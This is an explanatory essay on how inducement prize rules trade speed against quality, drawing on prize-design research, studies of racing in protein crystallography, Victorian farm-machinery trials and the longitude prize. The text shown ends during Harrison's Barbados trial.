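# Speed and Quality in Inducement Prizes and Engineering Challenges, and What They Suggest for Frontier AI

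## What is an inducement prize, and which of its rules reward speed?

An inducement prize is a sum of money that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever meets a stated goal. The British Parliament offered one in 1714 for a way of finding longitude at sea. In 1996 the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit, offered $10 million for a private crewed flight to the edge of space, and in the 2000s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran three contests for self-driving cars. These sponsors set the goal and let entrants choose the method. Many such contests pay whoever meets the goal first, which raises the suspicion that racing produces things that work once, on the day, and not very well afterwards. The same suspicion now applies to companies racing to build the most capable AI systems. Whether it is fair depends a good deal on the rules, which vary widely between contests.

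An inducement prize is one way of paying people to invent. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for the think tank Rethink Priorities, distinguishes inducement prizes from recognition prizes such as the Nobel, which honour past work. Inducement prizes also differ from research grants in who carries the risk. A grant-maker chooses a team and pays for its effort, whether or not the effort succeeds. A prize sponsor pays only for success, so entrants fund their own work and bear the loss if they fail, and the sponsor doesn't have to guess which team is best placed to do the job.

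Patents are the closer comparison. As the economist Heidi Williams explains in *Innovation Inducement Prizes* (2012), a patent gives an inventor the sole right to sell the invention for a fixed time, so the reward depends on what buyers will pay. The drawback is that high prices shut some buyers out. But a firm can charge more for a better product, so it has a reason to make improvements that no official thought to ask for. A prize sponsor has to state in advance what counts as success and how much it is worth. If the sponsor forgets to ask for durability, the prize gives competitors no reason to provide it.

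Modern prizes coexist with patents, though, and winners usually keep the rights to what they built. Many entrants also hope for later sales or publicity. Teams spent at least $100 million competing for XPRIZE's $10 million, and Kudymowa and colleagues, who did not check the individual figures, guess that large prizes typically draw in two to ten times their own value. So the contest rules are not a team's only incentive, since one that hopes to sell its machine afterwards has a reason beyond the prize to build it well.

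### The choices a designer makes

The National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) describes two main forms of inducement prize, which differ in what triggers payment. Under a race rule ("first-past-the-post"), the first entry to meet the goal wins. Under a tournament rule ("best-in-class"), the best entry by a fixed date wins, whenever its makers finished it. The council's committee generally preferred races with measurable goals, because they leave less to argue about. Tournaments seem to be more common in practice, according to *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026) by Challenge Works, a British organiser that has run more than 100 prizes. Economic theory mostly favours tournaments too, at least for a sponsor who cares more about performance than about the date. *A comparison of races and tournaments in the field*, by Blasco, Boudreau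 and colleagues, summarises the prediction that a tournament should produce results at least as good as a race, while a race may waste less effort by discouraging surplus entrants.

The committee recommended a small refinement of the race rule, which was to pay the first team to achieve the goal even if another team reports it first. Rewarding the first report encourages teams to submit half-checked results immediately. Under the committee's rule, a team with dated records proving its achievement can spend another month checking the result without losing its claim to the prize.

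Deadlines also affect speed. In a race with no closing date, the only time pressure comes from rivals, particularly the risk of pre-emption, in which a rival finishes first and one's own work loses some or all of its reward. The Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance, run by Challenge Works, offered £8 million for a test that could tell a doctor in under an hour whether an infection was bacterial. It stayed open for almost a decade, until a team met the threshold in 2024. A tournament does not reward finishing early, but its closing date can still make all entrants work faster.

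A quality floor is a minimum standard that an entry must meet to win anything. Netflix required entrants in its film-recommendation contest to beat the company's own algorithm by 10%. *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (2011), a theoretical paper, supports using a floor. In its model, a simple contest that rewards the best entry above a minimum comes within a factor of four of the best result that any finely tuned design could produce. A sponsor can also set the floor too high. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a cheap test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that was 99% accurate, cost under 25 cents and needed at most two hours of training to use. Nobody claimed the prize. Williams reports one explanation, that it had too many requirements, but adds that nobody can say whether a larger sum would have worked.

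The designer must also choose what the judges measure and how they check it. A narrow physical test is easy to judge, but it is also easy to choose the wrong one, because the test stands in for something the sponsor cannot yet observe. XPRIZE wanted commercial space travel, so it required two flights to 100 kilometres within two weeks, with no more than 10% of the craft's weight replaced in between. The second flight was a modest check that the first had not been a fluke. Expert panels can weigh more things at once, such as safety and commercial prospects, but this leaves more room for dispute. The National Research Council suggested that the sponsor's staff or a separate measuring organisation confirm a claim in a race, and that a second panel might verify the decision in a contest judged by experts. Challenge Works had its diagnostic test validated in ordinary doctors' surgeries before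 it paid, which is much more demanding than a demonstration in the inventor's laboratory.

Finally, a sponsor can give all the money to one winner, split it, or make partial awards for progress along the way. The NBER's *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* describes a software contest with 184 entrants in which the economists Graff Zivin and Lyons tested the first two options. They randomly assigned half the entrants to compete for a single prize of $15,000 and half to compete for ten prizes running from $6,000 down to $600. The judges did not know which group an entry came from. The single prize produced more novel work, but the contest was small and the result is little evidence of whether the software kept running. Kudymowa and colleagues also report work by Hofstetter and others on repeated contests, in which people who had won nothing under a winner-takes-all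 rule put in less effort the next time.

Splitting the money can also help when success looks unlikely. Entrants who can see that nobody has solved the problem grow pessimistic and quit. Hiding progress achieves nothing in a winner-takes-all contest, because any rival who had succeeded would already have taken the whole prize. According to an account from Columbia Business School, the economist Halac therefore recommends combining equal sharing with secrecy about progress for such problems. Sharing softens the effect of pre-emption because a team that finishes second still gets paid.

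### Two kinds of speed, three kinds of quality

"Speed" can mean two largely unrelated things. Early finish means that a team delivers its entry sooner than its rivals. Speed in the test is a measured performance, such as the time a vehicle takes over a course. The Archon X Prize for Genomics offered $10 million for a method that could sequence 100 human genomes in 10 days while meeting set standards of accuracy, completeness and cost. The 10-day limit concerned speed in the test, and a team could take years to develop the method. Pursuing either kind of speed can reduce quality, because a team short of time may skip testing and a vehicle driven harder may crash.

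Quality also has three parts: the score on the day of judging, reliability (how often an entry works again in conditions other than those in which it won), and usefulness afterwards. Even a perfectly reliable winner can fail on usefulness. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won in 1993 on the technical specification, but the sponsors had tied most of the money to sales of at least 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, apparently because the price put buyers off, and the sponsors never paid. Williams treats this as a partial success for the rules, since a prize that paid on specifications alone would have rewarded a product few people wanted. However, the sales condition added four years, and a small team without Whirlpool's resources might not survive such a wait.

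### One contest, three possible winners

An invented case shows how much the rules decide. Three teams are building a robot to carry medicine around a hospital.

| Entry | Ready in month | Success in repeated runs | Wins if the sponsor pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 70% | the first successful run |
| B | 14 | 95% | the first entry above a 90% floor |
| C | 15 | 99% | the best entry in month 18 |

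If the sponsor pays for the first successful run, A almost certainly wins. Its robot may fail on the first attempt, but it has a 97% chance of at least one success in three tries, and no rival appears for four months. If the sponsor also sets a floor of a 90% success rate, A drops out. B then wins the prize in month 14, and C gets nothing, although its robot is better and only one month behind. A floor in a race rewards quality only up to the floor, so a team at 95% with a rival close behind has good reason to submit rather than keep improving. Under the tournament, C wins, but the sponsor waits until month 18 for a robot that was ready in month 15.

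Whether the tournament is best depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose the hospital uses the winning robot steadily from the month of the award and never replaces it. If a failed run means only a lost delivery, B has made more successful deliveries than A by about month 25. C does not catch up with B until about month 113, more than nine years after the contest opened, because B starts four months earlier and its success rate is only four points lower. Now suppose that one failure, such as a wrong dose, does as much harm as twenty deliveries do good. In 100 runs, B's five failures outweigh its 95 successes, A does far worse, and only C does more good than harm. A race with a decent floor therefore suits a sponsor when delay does a lot of harm and failures do little, but when failures are dangerous it can reward a machine that nobody should use.

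The example treats the three robots as fixed, but in a real contest A's team would have read the rules and kept working to meet the 90% floor. It also assumes the judges know the true success rates, but real judges see only a handful of runs. A judge who requires ten clean runs in a row will reject B about two times in five, even though B deserves to pass.

### What researchers know about prizes

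Little research tests whether prizes work, and even less tests particular rules. At a 2019 National Academies workshop in Washington, the chair remarked that economists have written thousands of papers and textbooks on prize design, most of them theoretical (*The Role of Inducement Prizes*, 2020). Zorina Khan, an economic historian, told the workshop that prizes lack the error correction of markets because a panel decides what deserves the money. Kudymowa and colleagues had relatively low confidence in their own advice on prize design, which rested largely on small experiments.

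The main obstacle to measuring a prize's effect is that we rarely know what people would have built without it. Williams notes that sponsors had paid out all but a handful of roughly 200 prizes on one list, but this is little evidence that the prizes caused the work. Several firms were already investing in faster genome sequencing when the Archon prize was announced, and the sponsor may have picked that goal for the same reasons the firms did. Comparing progress before and after the announcement does not isolate the prize's effect, since other things change too.

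Many prizes may only speed up something that was coming anyway, but that can be very valuable. New vaccines have often reached poor countries 10 to 15 years after rich ones. In 2009 a group of donors promised to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries, an arrangement closely related to a prize. The vaccine would probably have reached those countries eventually, but Williams thinks the scheme was likely worth a great deal even if it only shortened the delay.

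*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) is the best attempt to get around the problem. It studied the annual farm machinery competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939. For part of that period the society rotated its prize categories on a strict schedule, so it could not have been choosing them because a technology was already booming. The prizes drew many more entrants and raised the quality of patents in the same fields, and medals had a larger effect than money. Kudymowa and colleagues found no other study establishing a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation output, and they doubt that these Victorian results apply well to modern contests. They also describe work by Sigurdson on the 2005 DARPA contest, which found that participants later published with more co-authors than comparable scientists did.

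Prize organisers admit that the evidence on prizes is limited. *Unlocking Smart Data* (2023), a review by Challenge Works and DeepSeer for the British government, reports no known rigorous experiment comparing a prize with a grant programme, though it fairly adds that good evidence on grants is also scarce. Three years later, Challenge Works (2026) still described the evidence on whether innovations would have happened anyway as "emerging", partly because every prize is different. Gök's *The impact of innovation inducement prizes* (2013) was blunter and warned that badly designed prizes could do harm. These researchers could count patents and co-authors, but neither measure shows whether the winning machine worked the following week. Evidence on reliability has to come from individual contests, mostly the few in which somebody ran the entries again.

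## Does racing to be first lower the quality of the result?

A team competing under a race rule has to decide when to stop improving its entry and submit it. More work makes the entry better but gives rivals more time to finish first. The model below illustrates this trade-off with numbers chosen for convenience.

An entrant who works for m periods produces an entry of quality 1 − e^(−m). Quality rises quickly at first and then more slowly towards a limit of 1, reaching 0.63 after one period, 0.86 after two and 0.95 after three. A rival finishes at a constant rate of λ per period, so the chance that the entrant is still first after m periods is e^(−λm). Only the winner is rewarded, in proportion to the quality of its entry, so the entrant should choose m to maximise (1 − e^(−m)) × e^(−λm).

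Working longer adds quality at the rate e^(−m) but risks losing the quality already achieved, at an expected rate of λ(1 − e^(−m)). The entrant should stop when these rates are equal, at a quality of 1/(1 + λ). That quality is 0.91 against a slow rival (λ = 0.1) and 0.50 against a rival who takes one period on average (λ = 1).

Changing the rules can raise quality even against the same fast rival. If the loser keeps a quarter of the reward, the entrant loses less by coming second, and the best quality to aim for rises to 0.67. A quality floor of 0.9 raises quality more, because anything below it earns nothing. But the entrant needs 2.3 periods to reach the floor, and if the rival keeps its old pace, the entrant has only a one-in-ten chance of getting there first.

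| Rule | Rival's rate (λ) | Periods of work | Quality | Chance of finishing first | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.91 | 79% | 0.72 |
| Winner takes all | 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Loser keeps a quarter | 1 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.33 |
| Winner takes all, floor of 0.9 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.09 |

On a scale where 1 means certain victory with a perfect entry, the quality floor cuts the entrant's expected reward from 0.25 to 0.09, so a team whose costs lie between those figures would stay out. If the floor also slows the rival, the entrant's chances of winning recover, so a floor mainly deters teams when a rival is already close to meeting it.

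The model leaves out a lot. The only drawback to taking longer is the risk that a rival finishes first, so an entrant with no rival would keep improving its work forever. Real teams have to pay wages, and they lose interest. The rival's pace is fixed, whereas two real rivals would each speed up in response to the other. Quality depends only on time, not on luck or skill, and competition never makes anyone work harder, although it often does in practice. The reward also grows with quality, which makes prizes look better than they should, since most races pay a fixed sum to whoever meets the goal.

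### A test with protein structures

Testing whether people behave this way requires many similar projects, some more competitive than others, and a measure of how well each was carried out. Such a measure is hard to find. Citation counts, for example, reflect how fashionable a subject is as well as how careful the work was. In *Race to the Bottom* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), Hill and Stein found both in structural biology, where scientists compete to publish first and an archive grades the results.

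Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, mostly by X-ray crystallography. A scientist first grows the protein into a crystal, which can take many months of trial and error. She then fires X-rays at the crystal, records the pattern they make, and adjusts a model of the atoms' positions until it fits the pattern. Journals require her to deposit the finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by 2018. If she rushes growing the crystal, her data will be blurrier, and if she rushes adjusting the model, it will fit the data less well.

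The archive's software computes or checks the quality scores, so scientists cannot flatter their own work. Hill and Stein combined three of the scores into one index:

- Resolution is the finest detail the data can show, much as in a photograph.
- R-free measures how badly the model fits a tenth or so of the data that the scientist set aside. Zero is a perfect fit, and a random jumble of atoms scores about 0.63.
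- The third score is the share of the protein's building blocks that the model bends at angles real proteins rarely adopt.

None of these depends on whether anyone cares about the protein.

They also estimated each project's potential, meaning how important it looked before anyone began it. To do this, they predicted each structure's citations over three years from facts available in advance, such as the kind of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. The predictions account for only about 18% of the variation in citation rank. They measured speed as the time between the X-ray session and the deposit, which leaves out the crystal-growing stage. They counted a race whenever one team's structure became public after another team had deposited its own version of the same protein. The archive keeps deposits secret until publication, or for a year at most, so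 the losers in these races had finished without seeing the winner's work.

Hill and Stein's theory extends the model above. Scientists first decide how much to spend on getting a project started and then how long to work on it, and the second team to finish still gets some credit. A project's importance raises the reward for careful and careless work alike, so it gives a scientist without rivals no reason to hurry. But important projects also attract rivals, and rivals give scientists a reason to hurry. Hill and Stein therefore expected the most important proteins to have the lowest-quality structures.

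That is broadly what they found in a sample of 20,434 structures, each the first solved for its protein. Among university and company scientists, they compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were nearly four percentage points more likely to end in a race, from a base of about 6%. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on the quality index.

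Hill and Stein tested several explanations for this pattern other than racing. To check whether it arose because careless scientists are drawn to fashionable proteins, they compared projects led by the same scientist. The quality gap remained but shrank to about half a standard deviation, and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. To check whether important proteins are harder to solve, they adjusted for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, which reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth.

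The best check uses scientists who care less about being first. Since the early 2000s, structural genomics consortia, many of them publicly funded, have been solving protein structures in bulk to fill gaps in the archive. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for everyone else. If important proteins were simply harder to solve, the consortia's quality should drop on them as much as other laboratories' does. It drops somewhat, but much less. The two groups score about the same on low-potential proteins, and a gap opens as potential rises. Subtracting the consortia's drop from the other laboratories' drop leaves 0.4 standard deviations and just over four months attributable to competition. Hill and Stein regard the 0.4 as conservative, since the consortia may care a little about being first.

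But the consortia weaken the simple idea that fast work is bad work. On average, they deposited their structures more than a year sooner than other laboratories, partly because they often didn't write a paper. They also listed more people per structure (about eight, compared with fewer than five) and worked on smaller proteins. The comparison accounts for any advantage that is the same for all proteins, but not for one that grows with a protein's importance.

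One result fits less well with the idea that racing lowers quality. Structures that actually ended up in a race were finished about five months sooner than others, but their quality was indistinguishable from the rest. Hill and Stein attribute this to noise. They argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that races recorded in the archive are a poor guide to that fear because many scientists rush to beat rivals who don't exist. This is plausible, but the same noise did not hide the difference in speed. To get around the noise, they compared human proteins with those of other organisms, since human proteins attract more competition for medical reasons. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures took about two months less and scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower on quality. This comparison works only if human proteins differ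 in no other way that affects quality. They are no larger than the others, which helps, but other properties can also make a protein hard to work with.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and randomly told them either that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing or that probably nobody was. The 309 respondents estimated that they would need an average of 17 months to finish without a rival and 11 months with one, about a third less. Those who expected a rival also planned fewer checks before submitting, but only by 3.4% on an index that ranged from repeating key experiments to proofreading. For the more substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment, the cut was between 5% and 10%. A larger survey, with 8,237 responses from structural biology and nine or so other fields,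 found much the same in most of them. Respondents may have described themselves too favorably, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied.

### What the rushed work cost

Lower scores matter only if somebody needs the quality. A rough structure can be enough to understand what a protein does. Designing a drug to fit the protein takes more precision, and a common rule of thumb is a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre). About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories don't meet that threshold, and about 45% don't meet the matching one for R-free. The number of drugs aimed at a protein also drops near these thresholds.

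Other scientists usually redo rushed work properly later. When Hill and Stein looked at the best structure ever deposited for each protein, they found that later work had recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to competition. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best structure took 4.1.

Whether a quick first attempt is wasteful depends on whether later work can build on it. Hill and Stein contrast protein structures with a survey of bird species' egg proteins. If the surveyor rushes out half the survey, somebody can add the rest later without repeating any work. But suppose a careful scientist needs a year to determine a protein structure at a resolution of 2.5 angstroms, and a hasty one reaches a coarser 3.0 in six months. A second scientist who wants 2.5 must grow new crystals and collect new data, which takes another year. The field then spends eighteen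 months getting a structure it could have had in twelve. Similarly, the sponsor of an inducement prize can accept a rough winner if engineers can refine it, but not if they have to start again.

Hill and Stein estimated how much scientists have spent since 1971 on solving protein structures again. They counted between 19,000 and 55,000 repeats, depending on which they included, and multiplied by about $120,000 per structure to get a total of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. If a structure costs anywhere from $80,000 to $160,000, the range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

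The top of that range is probably too high. It counts every repeated structure, including those that improved nothing, and scientists would have solved some proteins again anyway, for instance to see them attached to a different molecule. Some repeats also cost less than the original because the first structure can serve as a starting point. But the estimate leaves out other harms, such as the years in which drug designers had only a poor structure to work from. It also leaves out the effort that competition inspires, and Hill and Stein decline to say whether science would be better off with less competition.

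### What second place is worth

Competition for priority in science works much like an inducement prize under a race rule. The first team to deliver gets the larger reward, and by then the others have already done their work. But science differs greatly in that no sponsor sets the goal or the size of the reward. Editors and readers, who know the teams, give out the credit, and no judge tests the result against a threshold. The contest also continues after somebody wins.

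*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a companion study, examines how much a team loses by coming second. Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races in the Protein Data Bank between 1999 and 2017. In one, teams from the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University deposited nearly identical structures a week apart in 2013. Irvine's structure became public first. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations over five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a specialist journal and received 39.

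On average, the losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner, or 44% of the pair's total, mostly because losing papers appeared in less prestigious journals. Teams whose results came out within a month of the winner's had no measurable loss, while those about eight months behind lost roughly half. When a little-known laboratory beat a famous one, it received only 46% of the pair's citations, so reputation could outweigh priority.

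Scientists overestimate how much they lose by coming second. The 822 structural biologists who answered a survey guessed that the losing paper would get 59% fewer citations than the winner's, when the true figure is 21%. They also put the chance of a rival publishing first, after they had submitted their own paper, at 27%, when the archive suggests about 3%. Their fears have some basis, since scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work. But these overestimates could explain a good deal of rushing. In the illustrative model with a fast rival, an entrant who believes the loser keeps 41% of the winner's reward stops at a quality of about 0.85, while one who knows the true figure of 79% has no reason to hurry.

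Coming second sometimes made people more thorough. Hill and Stein found that teams who learned of a rival's success before they had finished their own protein structure spent 1.4 years longer on the project than teams already committed to a result. They added more proteins and wrote more about what the protein does. They had reason to do this only because a second paper was still worth something. A team that loses a winner-takes-all prize has no such reason to continue, unless perhaps it can sell its machine.

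The winners of these races produced structures about as good as the losers', with an average resolution of 2.32 angstroms against 2.33, so rewarding the first to finish didn't select the sloppiest entrants. If competition lowered quality, it did so for both groups.

None of these numbers carries over directly to prizes. A prize that pays the runner-up nothing should produce more rushing than science, where the runner-up gets 79% as many citations as the winner. But a prize sponsor can refuse to pay for poor work, while the scientific community is less strict about denying it credit. Crystallographers also rarely know what their rivals are doing, whereas teams in a public engineering contest often meet at the same test site.

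### Rules that ease the pressure

Hill and Stein suggest ending the race early as one way to reduce rushing. In their model, luck decides whether a project gets started and steady effort decides how good it becomes, so several rivals are useful at the beginning, when any of them might fail, but only do harm later. Crystallographers once had an informal custom like this. A team that announced it had grown crystals of a protein could usually expect others to let it finish without competition. The custom collapsed as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce. A prize sponsor could enforce a similar rule by contract, but it would work poorly for a goal where luck matters until the end.

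The other way is to make the rewards for first and second place more equal, as some journals have done by promising to consider papers whose results a rival has just published. Partial awards for second place in a prize have the same effect. In the illustrative model, giving second place a quarter of the reward raised quality from 0.50 to 0.67. If that money comes out of the winner's share, however, the contest may attract less effort.

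Contest theory offers some help with that choice, but much of it concerns whether anyone succeeds, not how good the result is. Halac, Kartik and Liu's *Contests for Experimentation* (2017) explains Halac's advice to combine equal sharing with secrecy when a goal may be impossible. The sponsor in the model wants one success and gains nothing from a second. Sharing the prize while announcing each success immediately is therefore wasteful, because it takes money from the first to succeed and gives it to people whose work the sponsor no longer needs. The model addresses how to keep people working on a doubtful problem and treats success as all or nothing, so a sponsor can't use it to judge whether the winning entry would have been better with another six months of work.

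Benkert and Letina's *Designing Dynamic Research Contests* (2020) addresses timing more directly, since it models a sponsor who can look at the results and decide when to stop. If the contestants are paying for the extra months of work, the sponsor will be tempted to let the contest drag on. Benkert and Letina therefore have the sponsor pay contestants a constant amount in every period while the contest runs, and a final prize when it stops, so that the sponsor has to weigh a better result against the cost of waiting. In their model, this arrangement achieves the best possible outcome. However, the sponsor must be able to recognise quality, which is often the hardest part of running a prize.

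Online prediction contests, such as those on Kaggle, show how people respond to news of their rivals. Entrants submit programs that predict something from data, and a public leaderboard ranks their scores during the contest. Seeing a strong rival might make an entrant work harder or give up, and theory alone doesn't determine which. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, from 2021, Lemus and Marshall combined data from Kaggle contests with an experiment in student competitions, and found that showing the leaderboard improved results on average. These contests run to a fixed deadline, so an entrant who sees a rival ahead has reason to improve their entry but not to submit it sooner. Kaggle also bases the final ranking on data that the leaderboard did not use, which penalises programs tuned too closely to the visible scores. Under a race rule, the same news might well make a trailing team rush or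 quit, but prediction contests don't test that.

### Prizes that raised quality

The Royal Agricultural Society of England also ran its farm machinery contests to fixed dates. It announced the categories a year ahead and judged the machines at its annual show, so nobody won by finishing first. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, a study of these contests, describes strict tests. Judges tried reaping machines on working farms during the harvest and measured how hard a horse had to pull each plough. In 1871 they sent traction engines over a course of nearly two miles, with rough ground and awkward bends. Testing cost about £2,000 a year by 1878, and the expense was a major reason the society later held fewer contests.

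The judges also enforced a minimum standard by withholding some of the prizes the society had offered. In the years with full records, the society announced 16 gold medals and awarded 13, and it paid out about three-quarters of the prize money it had advertised. The money was never the main attraction, since it covered only about a third of the price of one winning machine, but a medal was good advertising.

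The evidence that these contests improved inventions comes from 1856 to 1872, when prize categories rotated strictly. In those years, each extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents in the same field that year and 18% more patents whose owners later paid a £50 renewal fee, the study's measure of quality. The estimate for renewed patents becomes too uncertain to rely on when the analysis also accounts for prize money, and over the whole century there was no measurable effect on patents. Inventors who patented repeatedly did not appear to abandon other kinds of farm machinery for the prize categories, but they may have delayed patents until a show covered their category.

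A renewed patent is a sign that an invention had commercial value, but it does not show that the machine kept working. Many manufacturers disliked the system, and in 1855 a group of them complained that it operated as "an undue stimulus to competition". The study does not test whether the extra competition made the machines less dependable. However, the trials were strict and the society could withhold an award, so inventors had little to gain from a half-finished machine. In 1877, for example, the society offered a gold medal at Liverpool for a machine that would bind cut corn into sheaves. After a field trial, the judges decided that none of the entries worked well enough, including one by the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick, and they withheld the medal. The contest stayed open, and McCormick won with an improved machine at Bristol the following year.

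## Did the longitude rewards pay for a quick answer or a dependable one?

A navigator finds longitude, the distance east or west of a known place, by comparing local time, determined from the Sun, with the time at that place. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a clock that drifts by four minutes makes the calculated position wrong by one degree, or 60 nautical miles at the equator. In 1714, no clock could keep time that well for weeks on a rolling deck.

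In July 1714 the British Parliament promised a reward to the "First Author or Authors" of a method for finding longitude at sea. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Inventors* reproduces the terms: £10,000 for a method accurate to 60 miles, £15,000 for 40 miles and £20,000 for 30. The American Institute of Physics' *Book spotlight* (2025) puts £20,000 at more than 600 years' wages for a skilled tradesman. The word "first" made this a race, with three minimum standards of accuracy. But Parliament set no closing date and helped fund the work, so inventors had much less reason to hurry.

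As Baker explains in *Finding latitude in longitude* (2014), Parliament named 24 Commissioners to judge proposals. Any five who thought an idea promising could release money for trials, up to £2,000 in total. The Commissioners could also give lesser rewards for methods that missed all three limits but still helped the public. The large rewards came in halves, the first when the Commissioners agreed that the method protected ships within the dangerous 80 miles off the coast, and the second after a successful voyage to the West Indies. The method also had to be "practicable and useful", but Parliament did not specify how to establish this. Baker points out that the stated aims and requirements could conflict, as they did fifty years later.

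For the top reward, a clock's error had to stay under about two minutes, since half a degree of longitude is two minutes of time. A voyage to the West Indies took about six weeks, so the clock could stray from its known steady drift by no more than three seconds a day.

### Twenty-four years of rebuilding

For 23 years the Commissioners received no proposal worth a meeting. According to Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022), individual Commissioners rejected more than a hundred poor proposals in that time. William Whiston and Humphrey Ditton, the mathematicians who had lobbied for the reward, wanted anchored ships to let off fireworks so that passing crews could judge their distance by the time between the flash and the bang. AIP notes that the search acquired a reputation for crankishness close to that of perpetual motion. This probably made the Commissioners warier of anyone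 who claimed to have succeeded.

John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, brought his first sea clock (now known as H1) to London in 1735. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, which looks after his timekeepers, Harrison and the clock sailed to Lisbon for a trial in May 1736 on the *Centurion* and came home on the *Orford*. When land appeared, the officers took it for Start Point in Devon, but Harrison correctly identified it as the Lizard, some 60 miles further west.

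That landfall made Harrison's reputation, but it was a single rough check on the homeward leg. The Flamsteed Astronomy Society recounts that the *Centurion*'s captain, who could have given evidence about the outward leg, died soon after reaching Lisbon. History Today's *Longitude* describes documents that came to light much later, showing that the clock reached Lisbon with an error far larger than a prize trial would have allowed, which nobody reported at the time.

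Harrison therefore had good reason not to ask for a voyage to the West Indies. Eight Commissioners met in June 1737, apparently for their first formal meeting, and granted him £500 towards an improved clock, with £250 payable at once. They may well not have known about the Lisbon error, in which case they backed him on little evidence, but they risked only a fortieth of the top reward.

Harrison finished his second clock, H2, within the two years he had promised, then found a fundamental flaw in it and never sent it to trial. He started H3 in 1740 and worked on it for 19 years. In the previous section's illustrative model of racing, an entrant without rivals goes on improving forever, and Harrison came close to that. He had no serious competitor for roughly twenty years, and the Commissioners gave him further grants. He also had little to gain from submitting a clock he knew to be flawed,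 because one with an error of more than 60 miles could win only a lesser reward. With a rival close behind, he might have submitted it anyway.

In the early 1750s Harrison commissioned a watch with a radically new type of balance, the oscillating wheel that regulates a watch. It worked so well that he used the idea in his fourth timekeeper, H4, which looks like a large pocket watch and ticks five times a second. He finished it in 1759, 45 years after Parliament had offered the money. Harrison wrote in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767), a pamphlet from his later quarrel with the Board, that he thought the invention "sufficiently perfect" by the end of 1760 and applied for the final trial.

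### Jamaica

Harrison's son William sailed for Jamaica with the H4 watch in November 1761, after waiting five months at Portsmouth for orders. On the way he used the watch to predict, correctly, that the ship would reach Madeira sooner than the crew expected, and the captain asked to buy the next timekeeper the Harrisons made. When the ship reached Jamaica in January 1762, the Harrisons' supporters calculated that the watch was 5.1 seconds slow, an error of about one mile. The Act allowed an error of up to 30 miles.

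The sailing magazine Ocean Navigator has reconstructed where that figure came from. A watch that loses the same amount every day is as good as a perfect one if the navigator knows that amount, called its rate. At Portsmouth, observations of the Sun nine days apart showed that H4 had lost 24 seconds, or about 2.7 seconds a day. At that rate, it would lose about three and a half minutes over the 81-day trial. The watch's total error at Jamaica was more than three minutes, which would have failed the test without correction. Subtracting the expected loss left an error of 5.1 seconds.

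The correction was legitimate in principle, but the Harrisons had not declared a rate to the officials before the ship left. The rate was first published the following year in an anonymous tract, almost certainly by James Short, an astronomer who supported them. Gould, a naval officer who restored the timekeepers in the twentieth century, writes of a "declared rate" in *Longitude and Chronometers of the 18th Century* (1995), an essay generally on Harrison's side. The correction also applied a rate measured over nine days to a period of 81 days, so an error of one second at Portsmouth became nine seconds at Jamaica.

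Jamaica's own longitude was uncertain too. Charts and manuals of the 1760s misplaced the port by 32 to 60 seconds of time, when the whole allowance was about two minutes. Short used a better value, from a transit of Mercury observed in both London and Jamaica. It was still nine seconds out, and correcting it raises the watch's error from 5.1 seconds to about 14. The voyage made it likely that H4 was far more accurate than reckoning by course and speed, but it couldn't show that the watch had met the limit. Jonathan Betts, a curator at the National Maritime Museum, called the trial "next to useless" for lack of a rate.

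The Commissioners handled the checking badly as well. By Harrison's account, they appointed three people to do the calculations, refused to let him name someone to check them, and kept the results from him for three years. When the House of Commons had the results produced, he says, two of the three proved nothing and the third was in his favour. This is Harrison's version, but losing entrants have no reason to believe a verdict when the sponsor keeps the calculations secret.

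In minutes that the Cambridge Digital Library has put online, the Commissioners resolved that the experiments so far were insufficient and that the watch should go to the West Indies again. But they also judged it "an Invention of considerable Utility to the Public" and in 1762 awarded Harrison £2,500, payable in instalments. This lesser reward, which Parliament had provided for in 1714, let them acknowledge a promising result they couldn't yet confirm.

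### Barbados

The second trial was much better designed. The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne sailed ahead to Barbados in September 1763 to determine the island's longitude by observing Jupiter's moons. Their eclipses happen at the same instant for every observer, so comparing the local times of an eclipse in two places gives their difference in longitude. John Harrison worked out a sliding scale of corrections for temperature. William followed with the watch on the *Tartar* in March 1764, and the ship's captain certified to the Admiralty that parts of the test had gone as directed, according to Royal Museums Greenwich.

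By Gould's figures, H4 was off by 38.4 seconds when it reached Barbados after seven weeks. That corresponds to an error of 9.6 miles, about a third of what the strictest limit allowed.

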